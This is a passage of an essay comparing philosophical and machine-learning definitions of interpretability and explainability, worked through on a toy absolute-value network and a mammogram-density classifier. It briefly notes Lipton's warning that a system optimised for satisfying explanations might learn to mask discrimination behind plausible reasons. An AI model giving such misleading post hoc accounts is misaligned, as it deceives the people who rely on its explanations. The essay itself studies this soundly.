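# Definitions of Interpretability and Explainability in AI: Philosophical and Psychological Accounts

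## Terms of explanation and a small network to test them on

Interpretability research tries to make AI systems understandable to people. It mainly studies neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of having engineers write it out line by line. This learning, called training, consists of many small numerical adjustments. People who build networks and people who have to rely on them ask for systems that are "interpretable" or "explainable", but they disagree about what the two words mean, and some use them in opposite senses.

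Much of the disagreement stems from an odd situation in which the people who build the largest networks have complete access to them but say they cannot explain them. Anyone who holds a trained network can read every number in it, recompute any of its outputs exactly, and change any part of it midway through a computation to see what happens. No biologist has that kind of access to a cell. Yet Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that share, but the figure conveys how little Hilton thinks researchers understand.

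Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe studying a neural network as a reversal of the usual order of science. A physicist observes the weather and looks for equations that fit it, whereas someone who studies a network starts with the equations and has to run experiments to find out what they mean.

The phrase "black box" tends to hide this. Henry's (2026) blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* points out that it conflates the claim that nobody can look inside a network with the claim that nobody fully understands what they see there. The first claim is true for a customer who sends text to a company's model and gets text back, but false for anyone who has the model's numbers. Henry compares the network to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists completely mapped its 302 neurons in the 1980s but still argue about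 how it works.

### The parts of a network

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the standard description of a neural network. The network consists of simple connected units, also called nodes or neurons. Each connection has a **weight**, a number that is set during training and normally stays fixed afterwards. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's **activation**, which varies with the input. Units are arranged in **layers**: an input layer takes in the data, hidden layers transform it, and an output layer returns the result.

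In research on the insides of networks, a **feature** is either a property that a network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture, or the internal pattern that represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions of the first sense. They found "any function of the input" too broad. They also objected to "any property that humans understand", because it excludes properties a network might discover before people do. They leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but admitted that this was slightly circular.

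Finding the right description of a feature can take years. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cars and cats, so it seemed to represent a mix of unrelated properties. According to *Media Monitor*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share.

A **circuit** is a part of a network's computation that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. An **intervention** is a change inside the network, such as setting one unit's activation to zero, that a researcher makes to see its effects.

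### Network A

All of this fits into a network small enough to work through by hand. Call it network A. It takes in a number x and returns the absolute value of x, that is, the number without its sign. Its two hidden units both use a common non-linear function, ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The whole network is one line:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The positive-side unit computes ReLU(x) and has an incoming weight of 1. The negative-side unit computes ReLU(−x) and has an incoming weight of −1. The output adds the two activations, each with a weight of 1, so network A has four weights.

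When x = 2, the positive-side unit receives 2 and passes on 2. The negative-side unit receives −2 and passes on 0 because −2 is not positive. The output is 2 + 0 = 2. When x = −3, the positive-side unit receives −3 and passes on 0, while the negative-side unit receives 3 and passes on 3. The output is 0 + 3 = 3.

| Input x | Positive-side unit | Negative-side unit | Output | Output if the negative-side unit is set to 0 |
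|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last column shows an intervention. Silencing the negative-side unit leaves the output correct when x is 2 but makes it wrong when x is −3. A researcher could also copy an activation from one run into another. If x is 2 and the negative-side unit is set to 3, its value when x was −3, the output is 5.

Such experiments help test whether the unit represents anything. Following the philosopher Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the activation misrepresent. The negative-side unit seems to meet all three conditions. Its activation rises as x falls further below zero, the output depends on it, and forcing it to 3 when x = 2 makes the network add a negative part that x does not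 have.

Training can produce network A without anyone designing it by hand. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units to return the absolute values of three inputs. Apart from some rescaling of the weights, the result was three copies of network A, each with one neuron for the positive side of its input and one for the negative side.

### Explaining, justifying and predicting

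Philosophers of science distinguish two parts of an explanation. *The Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) calls the sentence that describes what is to be explained the **explanandum**, and the sentences that account for it the **explanans**. Its opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The explanandum is that the mercury column drops for a moment and then rises. The explanans is that the heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room, and that the mercury then warms and expands much more than the glass did. Later writers also use "explanandum" for the event itself. With network A, the explanandum might be that the output was 3 when x was −3.

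We should agree on the explanandum before we debate the explanans. "Why did network A return 3 for −3?", "why does it never return a negative number?" and "how did it come to have these weights?" are different questions, and the last calls for an account of the network's training. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, complain that most work on explainable AI leaves out the question about training. If a military robot's image-recognition system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know which parts of the image mattered. They will also want to know what in the training led to the mistake, since that may suggest where else the system will make it.

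Explaining an output differs from justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that ordinary English blurs the two, since explaining a decision often means defending it. One can justify the output 3 by pointing out that 3 is the absolute value of −3, without mentioning any hidden unit. If some damage changes the weight −1 to −2, the network returns 6 for x = −3. Nothing justifies the 6, but one can explain it just as well as the 3.

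A good track record is also a kind of justification. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a network that classifies mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. In a hospital trial, it agreed with expert assessments 94% of the time on whether tissue was dense. That is a reason to rely on its next classification, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the image as it did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network that people trust only for its track record to an oracle. In their example, an AI recommends a stock, and the investor would like to know about the business as well as the AI's past success, especially if the AI might have aims of its own.

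Prediction is harder to distinguish from explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that the two had the same logical form and differed only in timing. On their view, the same premises explain an event if someone supplies them afterwards and predict it if someone derives it from them beforehand. The usual counterexample is a flagpole. One can calculate the length of its shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow's length. The height of the pole follows just as rigorously from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but this does not explain why the pole is that high. The same problem arises in Network A. If the output is 3 and x was negative, then x must have been −3, but this does not explain why x was −3.

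### What would explain the output 3?

Someone who asks why network A returned 3 for −3 could get at least four answers.

One possible explanation is the list of **weights**. The output follows by arithmetic from the four weights, the input and the definition of ReLU. Erasmus and colleagues accept this as an explanation, and they also accept the corresponding list for the 18-layer mammogram network. In their view, a longer list is harder to understand but is still an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a trace always exists and that it formally proves that this input gives this output, but they deny that it is usually a *good* explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Sheh and Monteath make a similar point about printing out all of a network's weights and activations. The printout comes from the process that made the decision, but nobody can use it for any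 but the most trivial problems. This dispute hardly matters for a network with four weights, but it accounts for most of the disagreement about networks with millions.

How much a reader can learn from a network's weights is partly an empirical question. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of many small networks, with tasks such as repairing a network or finding the largest output it can produce. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. It passed all 448 tests that could be answered from the weights alone. Where the answer depended on how the network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs, it passed 514 of 742. Some of that gap came from Astra's mistakes,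 since in the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, it had relied on false assumptions without checking them. But the gap also makes sense because the weights determine what a network computes for every possible input but do not include the photographs, and many of the things people want explained concern what a network does with photographs.

Another answer is the **rule** that the network drops the sign. This is much shorter than the arithmetic and covers inputs that nobody has tried. One might object that it only redescribes what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose entry for a species can be accurate in every detail yet explain nothing that a biologist wants to know about the species. But the rule does bring a particular case under a general regularity, which is close to what Hempel and Oppenheim took explanation to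 be. Either way, the rule doesn't describe the inside of the network, and it would hold equally of a network that produced the same outputs differently. A person who knew only the rule would have no reason to expect a 0 after someone silences the negative-side unit.

The **roles of the hidden units** supply that reason. The positive-side unit lets positive numbers through and the negative-side unit flips negative ones, so for x = −3 the negative-side unit produced the whole output. This account rightly leaves out some details of the weights, since doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it changes no output. It also depends on the units having clear roles. Elhage and colleagues trained another network to return the absolute values of 100 inputs with only 40 hidden units, where a pair of units for each input would have taken 200. When the inputs were almost always zero,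 every hidden unit ended up handling a mixture of inputs. The rule for each input is still "drop the sign", though the network follows it only approximately, and the roles of the units are much harder to describe. The example shows that a network with a simple rule need not have simple parts, although Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

The last term is **purpose**. Suppose an engineer has put network A into a heating system to measure how far a room is from its target temperature, whether too warm or too cold. Then the output was 3 because the room was three degrees too cold and the system needed the size of the gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations by purpose *telic*, and give the example that the heart exists to pump blood. They place such explanations outside mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by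 their internal workings, because a purpose is not a chain of causes from input to output. Nobody could infer the purpose from the four weights either, since the same weights would work as well in a program that checks a bank's accounts. But we need some purpose or standard from outside the network to call the damaged network's 6 a mistake.

These answers sit at different levels in a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The implementation level concerns how a machine physically carries out a computation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the arithmetic on a network's weights there. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and the representations, including the roles of the units. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute, so it covers both the rule and the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers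 know essentially everything, formally speaking, about a network's implementation but lack knowledge of the other levels. If they are right, the claim that anyone can read a network but nobody can explain it is less paradoxical than it sounds, because people can read the weights without knowing the steps, the rule or the purpose.

Sheh and Monteath similarly attribute much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable to people expecting different types of explanation. The disagreement remains, because people who define "explainable" and "interpretable" still have to choose which explanations count. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the list of weights is enough to make an output explainable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an account that matches the network's internal steps, which the rule for network A does not provide on its own.

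## How machine learning researchers define the two words

Researchers have been building models they call interpretable since at least the early 1990s, but few of them defined the term. Four papers from 2016 to 2018 supplied many of the definitions still in use. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable as if everyone agreed on what the word meant. Lipton found that it covered several distinct ideas and sorted them into two groups: transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model and may not explain how it works.

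### Understanding the model itself

Lipton describes three levels of transparency. One is **simulatability**, which a model has if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Network A has it, since the calculation for x = −3 takes a few seconds. "Reasonable" is subjective, and simulatability may mean either that a person can follow the calculation for one input or that they can survey the whole model. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, can have over a million end points if it is 20 yes-or-no questions deep. A person could follow any one decision, which involves only 20 questions, but could not survey the whole tree.

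**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Network A passes again, because each hidden unit has a clear role. The network with 100 inputs and 40 hidden units fails, because each unit handled a mixture of inputs. Lipton warns that intuitive explanations of parts can be fragile. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on "vaccinated" seems to show how vaccination relates to the risk of flu, but whether it is positive or negative can depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as inputs.

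**Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Lipton says that no comparable guarantee exists for deep (many-layered) networks. Even network A lacks this kind of transparency. Its weights can be rescaled without changing any output, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the absolute value equally well and training has no unique solution.

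Later papers kept Lipton's labels but sometimes changed their meanings. The widely used survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) nests the levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If "algorithmically transparent" keeps Lipton's meaning, network A is a counterexample. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares the performance of different kinds of models, calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and follows Lipton's three levels. But it defines algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical process that leads from input to output. Any network with published weights would seem to meet that definition, including the deep networks that Lipton gave as examples of models *without* algorithmic transparency.

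Lipton accepts the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks only at the level of algorithmic transparency. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one whose inputs are elaborate combinations of the original data is not decomposable. A compact neural network may be more simulatable and decomposable than such linear models.

### Accounts produced after training

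Lipton's post hoc group includes written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. It also includes explanations that list similar cases, such as a report that the model classified a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours.

Post hoc interpretability is the only kind that people have. Nobody can step through the calculations in a doctor's brain, and a doctor may use one process to decide and another to explain the decision. So anyone who says that doctors are interpretable and neural networks are not is probably using two different definitions. Lipton warns that post hoc explanations can still mislead. Admissions officers have cited virtues such as "leadership" to disguise racial or gender discrimination, and a program optimised to give satisfying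 explanations might learn to do the same.

Rudin (2018) distinguishes interpretable from explainable machine learning in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For Rudin, an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the domain. The constraint might limit the model to a few variables, or force its prediction to rise whenever a certain variable rises. Rudin argues that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition because the right constraint depends on the domain. Explainable machine learning starts with a black box and adds a second model that mimics most of the black box's behaviour.

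Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. It requires more than 130 factors. A model with three if-then rules that use only age and number of past crimes is about as accurate. The rules are interpretable in Rudin's sense, and nobody needs a second model to explain them.

Rudin argues that the second model is unfaithful to what the black box computes, and would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also finds the usage confusing, since philosophers use "explanation" for statements about the causes of something. For Mittelstadt, the second model is a tool from which people can derive such statements, which means it is not yet an explanans in Hempel and Oppenheim's terms.

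In Rudin's sense, a model is a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Network A, with its four weights, would therefore become a black box if a company kept it secret. Mechanistic interpretability is also hard to place in this scheme. The networks it studies are uninterpretable in Rudin's sense because nobody constrained them to be understandable, but it tries to find out what happens inside them rather than merely mimic their outputs.

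### Definitions that depend on a person

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition does not specify whether the explanation comes from the model's own structure or from a second model. It also depends on what "explain" and "understandable" mean, and Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that they had no formal definition of explanation. They proposed to make the idea precise through experiments, because researchers had so far relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

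They distinguished three kinds of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts the real users to work on the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the system's help, while researchers check whether its explanations lead them to spot more errors. Explanations written by other people serve as a baseline.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives people, often without special expertise, a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.
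- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in, such as the number of variables in a model. This mainly makes sense after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something they care about.

Someone who knows only that network A drops the sign of its input would get a perfect score on the prediction task. They could also say that changing the input from −3 to −5 would make the output 5, yet they would know nothing about the hidden units. So a person can do well on these tests without knowing anything about how the model works, whereas transparency in Lipton's sense requires some understanding of this.

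Miller's survey of what the social sciences can teach AI researchers, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Both mean "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition taken from Biran and Cotton. An observer can gain that understanding from an explanation or from a system whose decisions are inherently easier to understand, so a model can be explainable in Miller's sense even if nobody explains it. Displaying the complete chain of causes may not count as an explanation, since most people could not make sense of it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher would accept a list of the mammogram network's weights as an explanation, but under Miller's definition the list does little to make the network explainable unless the observer can follow it.

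Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also prefer to treat the two words as synonyms, partly because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction. They would define the shared concept in terms of understanding.

Researchers could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it is interpretable, because they define the word differently. Suppose a network with millions of weights classifies tumours, and a separate program lists the earlier cases each tumour resembles. Lipton would call the network interpretable post hoc but not transparent. Rudin would call it an uninterpretable black box with a doubtful "explanation" attached. Doshi-Velez and Kim would test whether the list helps doctors to diagnose. Miller would consider whether the doctor comes to understand what caused the classification, and the list may not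 be enough for that.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

The word "interpretability" has since come to refer more to the inner workings of models, but not for everyone. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems, most of them in industry and the rest at universities. Ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Ten also said that explainability means explaining the model's outputs, which one of them thought possible "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". Yet seven said that the words are interchangeable. With only 15 interviewees, at least two must have both defined interpretability as understanding the model itself and called the two words interchangeable.

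The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, and only 15 of the 94 experts the researchers contacted took part. All 15 used techniques that test how changing words in the input affects the prediction. By the majority's definitions, this is work on explainability and does not require interpretability. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the academics defined the terms less consistently than those in industry did.

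The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish the two words differently in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant science. Interpretability in their sense mainly concerns the form of a model, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant has. An image network is interpretable but not explainable if someone can interpret it by inspecting the patterns it has learned but cannot connect those patterns with anything a physicist knows.

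Explainability in this sense depends heavily on information from outside the network. Anyone can read Network A's structure, but we can't work out from it what x is. Once we learn that x is the difference between a room's temperature and its target, we can connect the negative-side unit with cold rooms. If we had found the same four weights in an unlabelled file, the network would be interpretable but not explainable, because we wouldn't know what x stood for.

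Different machine learning researchers use the two words in nearly opposite ways. Rudin uses "explainable machine learning" for models that are *not* interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues hold that, in general, "explainable-but-not-interpretable models do not exist", because one has to interpret some part or behaviour of a model before relating it to anything else. In Rudin's account, a second, simple model is supposed to explain a black box. Physicists, by contrast, often train a black box as the second model, a fast substitute for a slow simulation, and the simulation then supplies much of the explanation.

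Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, whether an event, a model or somebody else's account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. If a credit-scoring program rejects a loan application, for example, an analyst first has to make sense of the program's data, workings and output. The analyst then writes a letter to the applicant, who has to make sense of it. For Zhong, the letter can also be more or less interpretable, whereas most of the earlier definitions apply the word only to models or their decisions.

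Zhong also sorts the literature by how authors relate the two words. Some hold that interpretable models can explain their outputs by default, some that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably. Confusingly, Zhong describes the first group as treating interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability. If interpretability is only a prerequisite, then every explainable model is interpretable, which is the second group's view.

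| Author | Interpretability | Explainability | Property of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency, or post hoc interpretability | No separate definition | A model, its parts, its training algorithm, or what people learn from it afterwards |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Ability to explain or present in terms a human understands | No separate definition | A system in relation to a person |
| Rudin | A form constrained to be useful or to fit the domain | A second model mimics a black box | A model's form; a pair of models |
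| Miller | Degree to which an observer can understand a decision's cause | Same as interpretability | A decision in relation to an observer |
| Two thirds of those whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed | Understanding the inner workings | Explaining an output | A model; its outputs |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding or approximating the inner workings | Mapping these onto domain knowledge | A model's structure; its scientific content |
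| Zhong | Degree to which an observer can derive understanding | Capacity to construct and communicate an account | An observer's reading; a speaker's account |

### Does the field need a definition?

One response to this disagreement is to stop looking for the right definition. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues for something close to this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). The argument runs roughly as follows:

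1. "Interpretable" and its relatives have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few variables, is a correct formal definition of it.
3. In many cases, people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination.
4. They can pursue those ends in ways that do not look like interpreting an algorithm.
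5. Treating interpretability as the goal therefore excludes good solutions, and researchers should discuss the ends directly where possible.

The variety of definitions supports the first premise. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan adds that researchers often don't say whether they want to understand a prediction, the inner workings behind it, or its justification. The last two are different in people too, since people justify their answers without describing their neurons.

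Casper (2023) illustrates the fourth premise with a parable in *EIS II*, a blog post on interpretability research. In 2015, users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice painstakingly identifies the neurons that seem responsible, but when another researcher edits the network based on her findings, it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people. He suggests more representative data, and retraining mostly fixes the problem. Because the story is invented, it shows that Bob's approach could work better than Alice's, but not how often it does. A commenter on the post noted that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This also stopped the software from labelling people as gorillas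 without using interpretability, but it did little to improve how well the network recognised people.

More recently, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* for requiring justifiability instead of interpretability. They define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct, and contend that procedural fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions depend less on seeing the algorithm's inner workings than on this ability. A rejected loan applicant may want that kind of understanding. But the definition relies on "understanding" as heavily as Doshi-Velez and Kim's does. It also offers little to an engineer whose network has made a mistake, since no one can understand why a wrong decision is correct.

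The weakest part of Krishnan's argument is the assumption that people can state their ends well enough to pursue them directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that interpretability is needed exactly when they cannot. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or be biased. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated it lower for patients with asthma. Those patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needs urgent care would have put them in danger. Better accuracy on past patients would not have exposed the problem. Someone who could read what the model had learned about asthma might have noticed it without knowing beforehand what to look for.

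Beisbart and Räz similarly object that Krishnan's conclusion is "too quick". Interpretability may be valuable in itself or, like money, because it serves so many purposes. The comparison with money seems the better reply, since one can accept that interpretability is a means and still deny that this makes it dispensable. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

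Even if Krishnan is right about the ends, researchers who measure interpretability still have to say what they are measuring. Lipton concluded that any claim about it "should fix a specific definition". For example, a network that computes 2 × ReLU(x) − x returns the absolute value, as network A does: for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3, and for x = 2 it gives 4 − 2. Because it has a direct connection from input to output, it needs only three weights, so it is more interpretable than network A if we count weights. But its parts are harder to describe, because it doubles positive numbers and then subtracts the excess, so network A is arguably more decomposable. Two laboratories using these different definitions could each be right that their own network was the more interpretable.

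Krishnan's claim that we can often do without interpretability also needs a definition of the word. Casper concludes that no particular definition matters, and regards examining a dataset, scoring a model on test data and tracing its circuits as essentially the same kind of activity. If so, Bob was still using interpretability when he looked at the training data, in a form that takes less work. He did without it only if the word means something narrower, such as transparency in Lipton's sense.

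## Explanation: four philosophical models applied to neural networks

Philosophers of science have argued about what counts as an explanation since the 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues think that AI researchers have largely ignored the results. They take four theories of explanation that philosophers developed for science in general and apply them to neural networks as they would to any other phenomenon. They conclude that networks of any size are already explainable, but that people don't understand the explanations.

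In all four theories, an explanation has an explanandum, an explanans and some process that connects them, such as a deduction. The theories differ on what belongs in the explanans and what the process is.

### The mammogram classifier

The test case is a network that classifies mammograms by breast density. Dense tissue raises a woman's risk of breast cancer and can also hide tumours on the image. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built the classifier on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design for classifying images. It assigns each mammogram to one of four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. The researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women and trained the network on 41,479 of the images. On test images, the network matched the original radiologist's rating 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time when the choice was only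 between dense and not dense. In the clinic, the figures were 90% and 94%.

The clinical figures are higher than those from the main test, but they partly measure radiologists' willingness to accept the network's ratings. MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer* reports that radiologists in the clinic saw the network's rating when they opened a scan, then accepted or rejected it. They accepted 10,149 of 10,763 ratings on the two-way question, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*. A radiologist who is unsure about a borderline case may well let the network's rating stand. In a separate experiment, five radiologists rated 500 mammograms without seeing the network's ratings or one another's. The network's agreement with their consensus, measured by kappa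 (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.78, compared with 0.67 in the main test and 0.85 in the clinic.

Some evidence also suggests that the network changed how radiologists rate density. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) compared 85,124 mammograms from 2017 and 2019 at three sites, two of which introduced the network in between. The odds of a "dense" rating fell by 7% and 19% at those two sites but rose by 13% at the third. So an explanation of the 94% has to mention the radiologists as well as the network.

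### What each model requires

In Hempel and Oppenheim's **deductive-nomological** (DN) model, an explanation is a sound deductive argument that depends on at least one law of nature or law-like statement. For example, a steel bearing's movement across a flat table can be explained by the law that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close to the bearing. To explain why the classifier put a mammogram in a certain category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the numbers that encode the image, the network's connections and weights, and the law that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The category then follows by arithmetic. They also list the output value among the premises, which looks like a mistake, because the deduction works without it and an argument that assumes its conclusion explains nothing.

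Hempel designed the **inductive-statistical** (IS) model for events that no law guarantees. A statistical law and some facts about the case support the explanandum without entailing it. For example, a patient's mutated BRCA1 gene, together with the law that this mutation increases the probability of breast cancer, explains why she has the disease. For the classifier, Erasmus and colleagues change the explanandum to why the network is accurate in general. They use details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the nature of the training images as the facts.

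Salmon's (1984) **causal-mechanical** (CM) model explains an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. That structure consists of causal processes, such as a sound wave moving through air, and causal interactions, in which processes meet and modify each other. The model explains noise cancellation by citing two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, and their interference. In the classifier, Erasmus and colleagues count feeding in the image and each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions.

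The **new mechanist** (NM) model explains a phenomenon by identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, without gaps, from a starting condition to an end condition. Protein synthesis, for example, begins when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and ends when the ribosome releases the protein. In network A, the entities are the units, the activities are adding and applying ReLU, and the process runs from the arrival of x to the output. One could describe the classifier in the same way, or go down to the circuitry of the chip. Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the units and layers, because mechanists usually stop at the level their discipline treats as unproblematic. Even a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, fits the model, because one can write out its loops as a longer series of steps.

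### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues take the four models in turn and argue that each supports the claim that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They call this claim the **indefeasibility thesis**.

If we replace a law in a DN explanation with more detailed laws that together entail it, the conclusion still follows. For example, we could explain network A's output of 3 with the rule that the network drops the sign of its input. If we replace that rule with the four weights and the definition of ReLU, the explanation gets longer, but the deduction is still valid. The same would hold for a standard ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights.

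Adding to an explanation can still make it worse. Suppose someone explains why a spoonful of salt dissolved by saying that all salt dissolves in water, then adds that a magician had hexed the salt. The hex is irrelevant, but the deduction still works unless they replace the law with the false claim that all and only hexed salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way the hex is. That may be true of a whole network, but parts of it are often irrelevant to a particular output. When x is 2, network A's negative-side unit passes on 0, so the weight from that unit to the output could be any number without changing the output.

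They argue that discovering further causal processes, interactions, entities or activities makes a CM or NM explanation harder to follow but doesn't change what kind of explanation it is, since "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less". For IS explanations, they say that new facts may raise or lower the probability of the explanandum, but that the inference is still inductive. The IS argument is the weakest of the four, for reasons given below.

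*Interpretability and Unification* (Erasmus and Brunet, 2022) stresses that the thesis is about whether something counts as an explanation, not whether it is a good one: "Unimpressive explanations are still explanations."

### Accuracy against explainability

The thesis is their answer to a common belief that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate. If difficult tasks require complex networks, complex networks are hard to explain, and people need an explanation to judge whether to trust a system, then the more accurate a system is, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it. This consequence of the belief is strange because accuracy should count in favour of trust.

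Erasmus and colleagues reply that complexity affects understanding, which depends partly on the person, but does not affect explainability. If there is a trade-off, it is between accuracy and understanding.

This removes the paradox as they state it, but a hospital must still choose between a short checklist and an 18-layer network. People who ask for explainable systems so they can decide whether to trust them presumably want explanations that somebody can follow. Still, the new description makes it easier to see that if the problem is that readers can't follow an explanation, the hospital could keep the complex network and look for a better explanation of it.

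The thesis does not address how often greater accuracy comes with less understanding, which is an empirical question. Rudin's three rules about age and past crimes were about as accurate as COMPAS, so in that case choosing the simpler model would sacrifice little or no accuracy. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that neuroscientists who use neural networks face any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding, though they agree that the networks are hard to understand. But they mean understanding of the brain, and a model might help with that even if the model itself is hard to understand.

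### Is a network's function a law?

Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that none of the four models applies to neural networks. The main objection to the DN explanation is that it contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and said this excludes any statement equivalent to a finite list of facts about particular things. Páez says a description of a trained network is such a list, because it gives the value of each weight.

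The statement that network A returns absolute values is about one particular network, and stops being true if someone edits a weight, even though the network's function covers far more than a finite list of cases. Network A would return 7 for −7 even if nobody ever tried it. Erasmus and colleagues also use an absolute-value network as an example, and call its function a "law" in quotation marks.

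We can generalize the statement to say that anything that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) gives the absolute value of x. This generalization has no exceptions, but it is a theorem, not a law of nature. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes the related complaint that most philosophical accounts of explaining these systems rely on theories of scientific explanation and neglect the systems' mathematical nature. The theorem gives the value of ReLU(−3) + ReLU(3), but it doesn't explain why a machine returned 3, because a faulty machine might have returned something else.

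The missing premise seems to be that computers carry out the arithmetic in their programs. That is an empirical generalisation about a very large class of machines. With it, the explanation looks like this:

- **Law:** A computer that is working properly returns the result of the calculation its program specifies.
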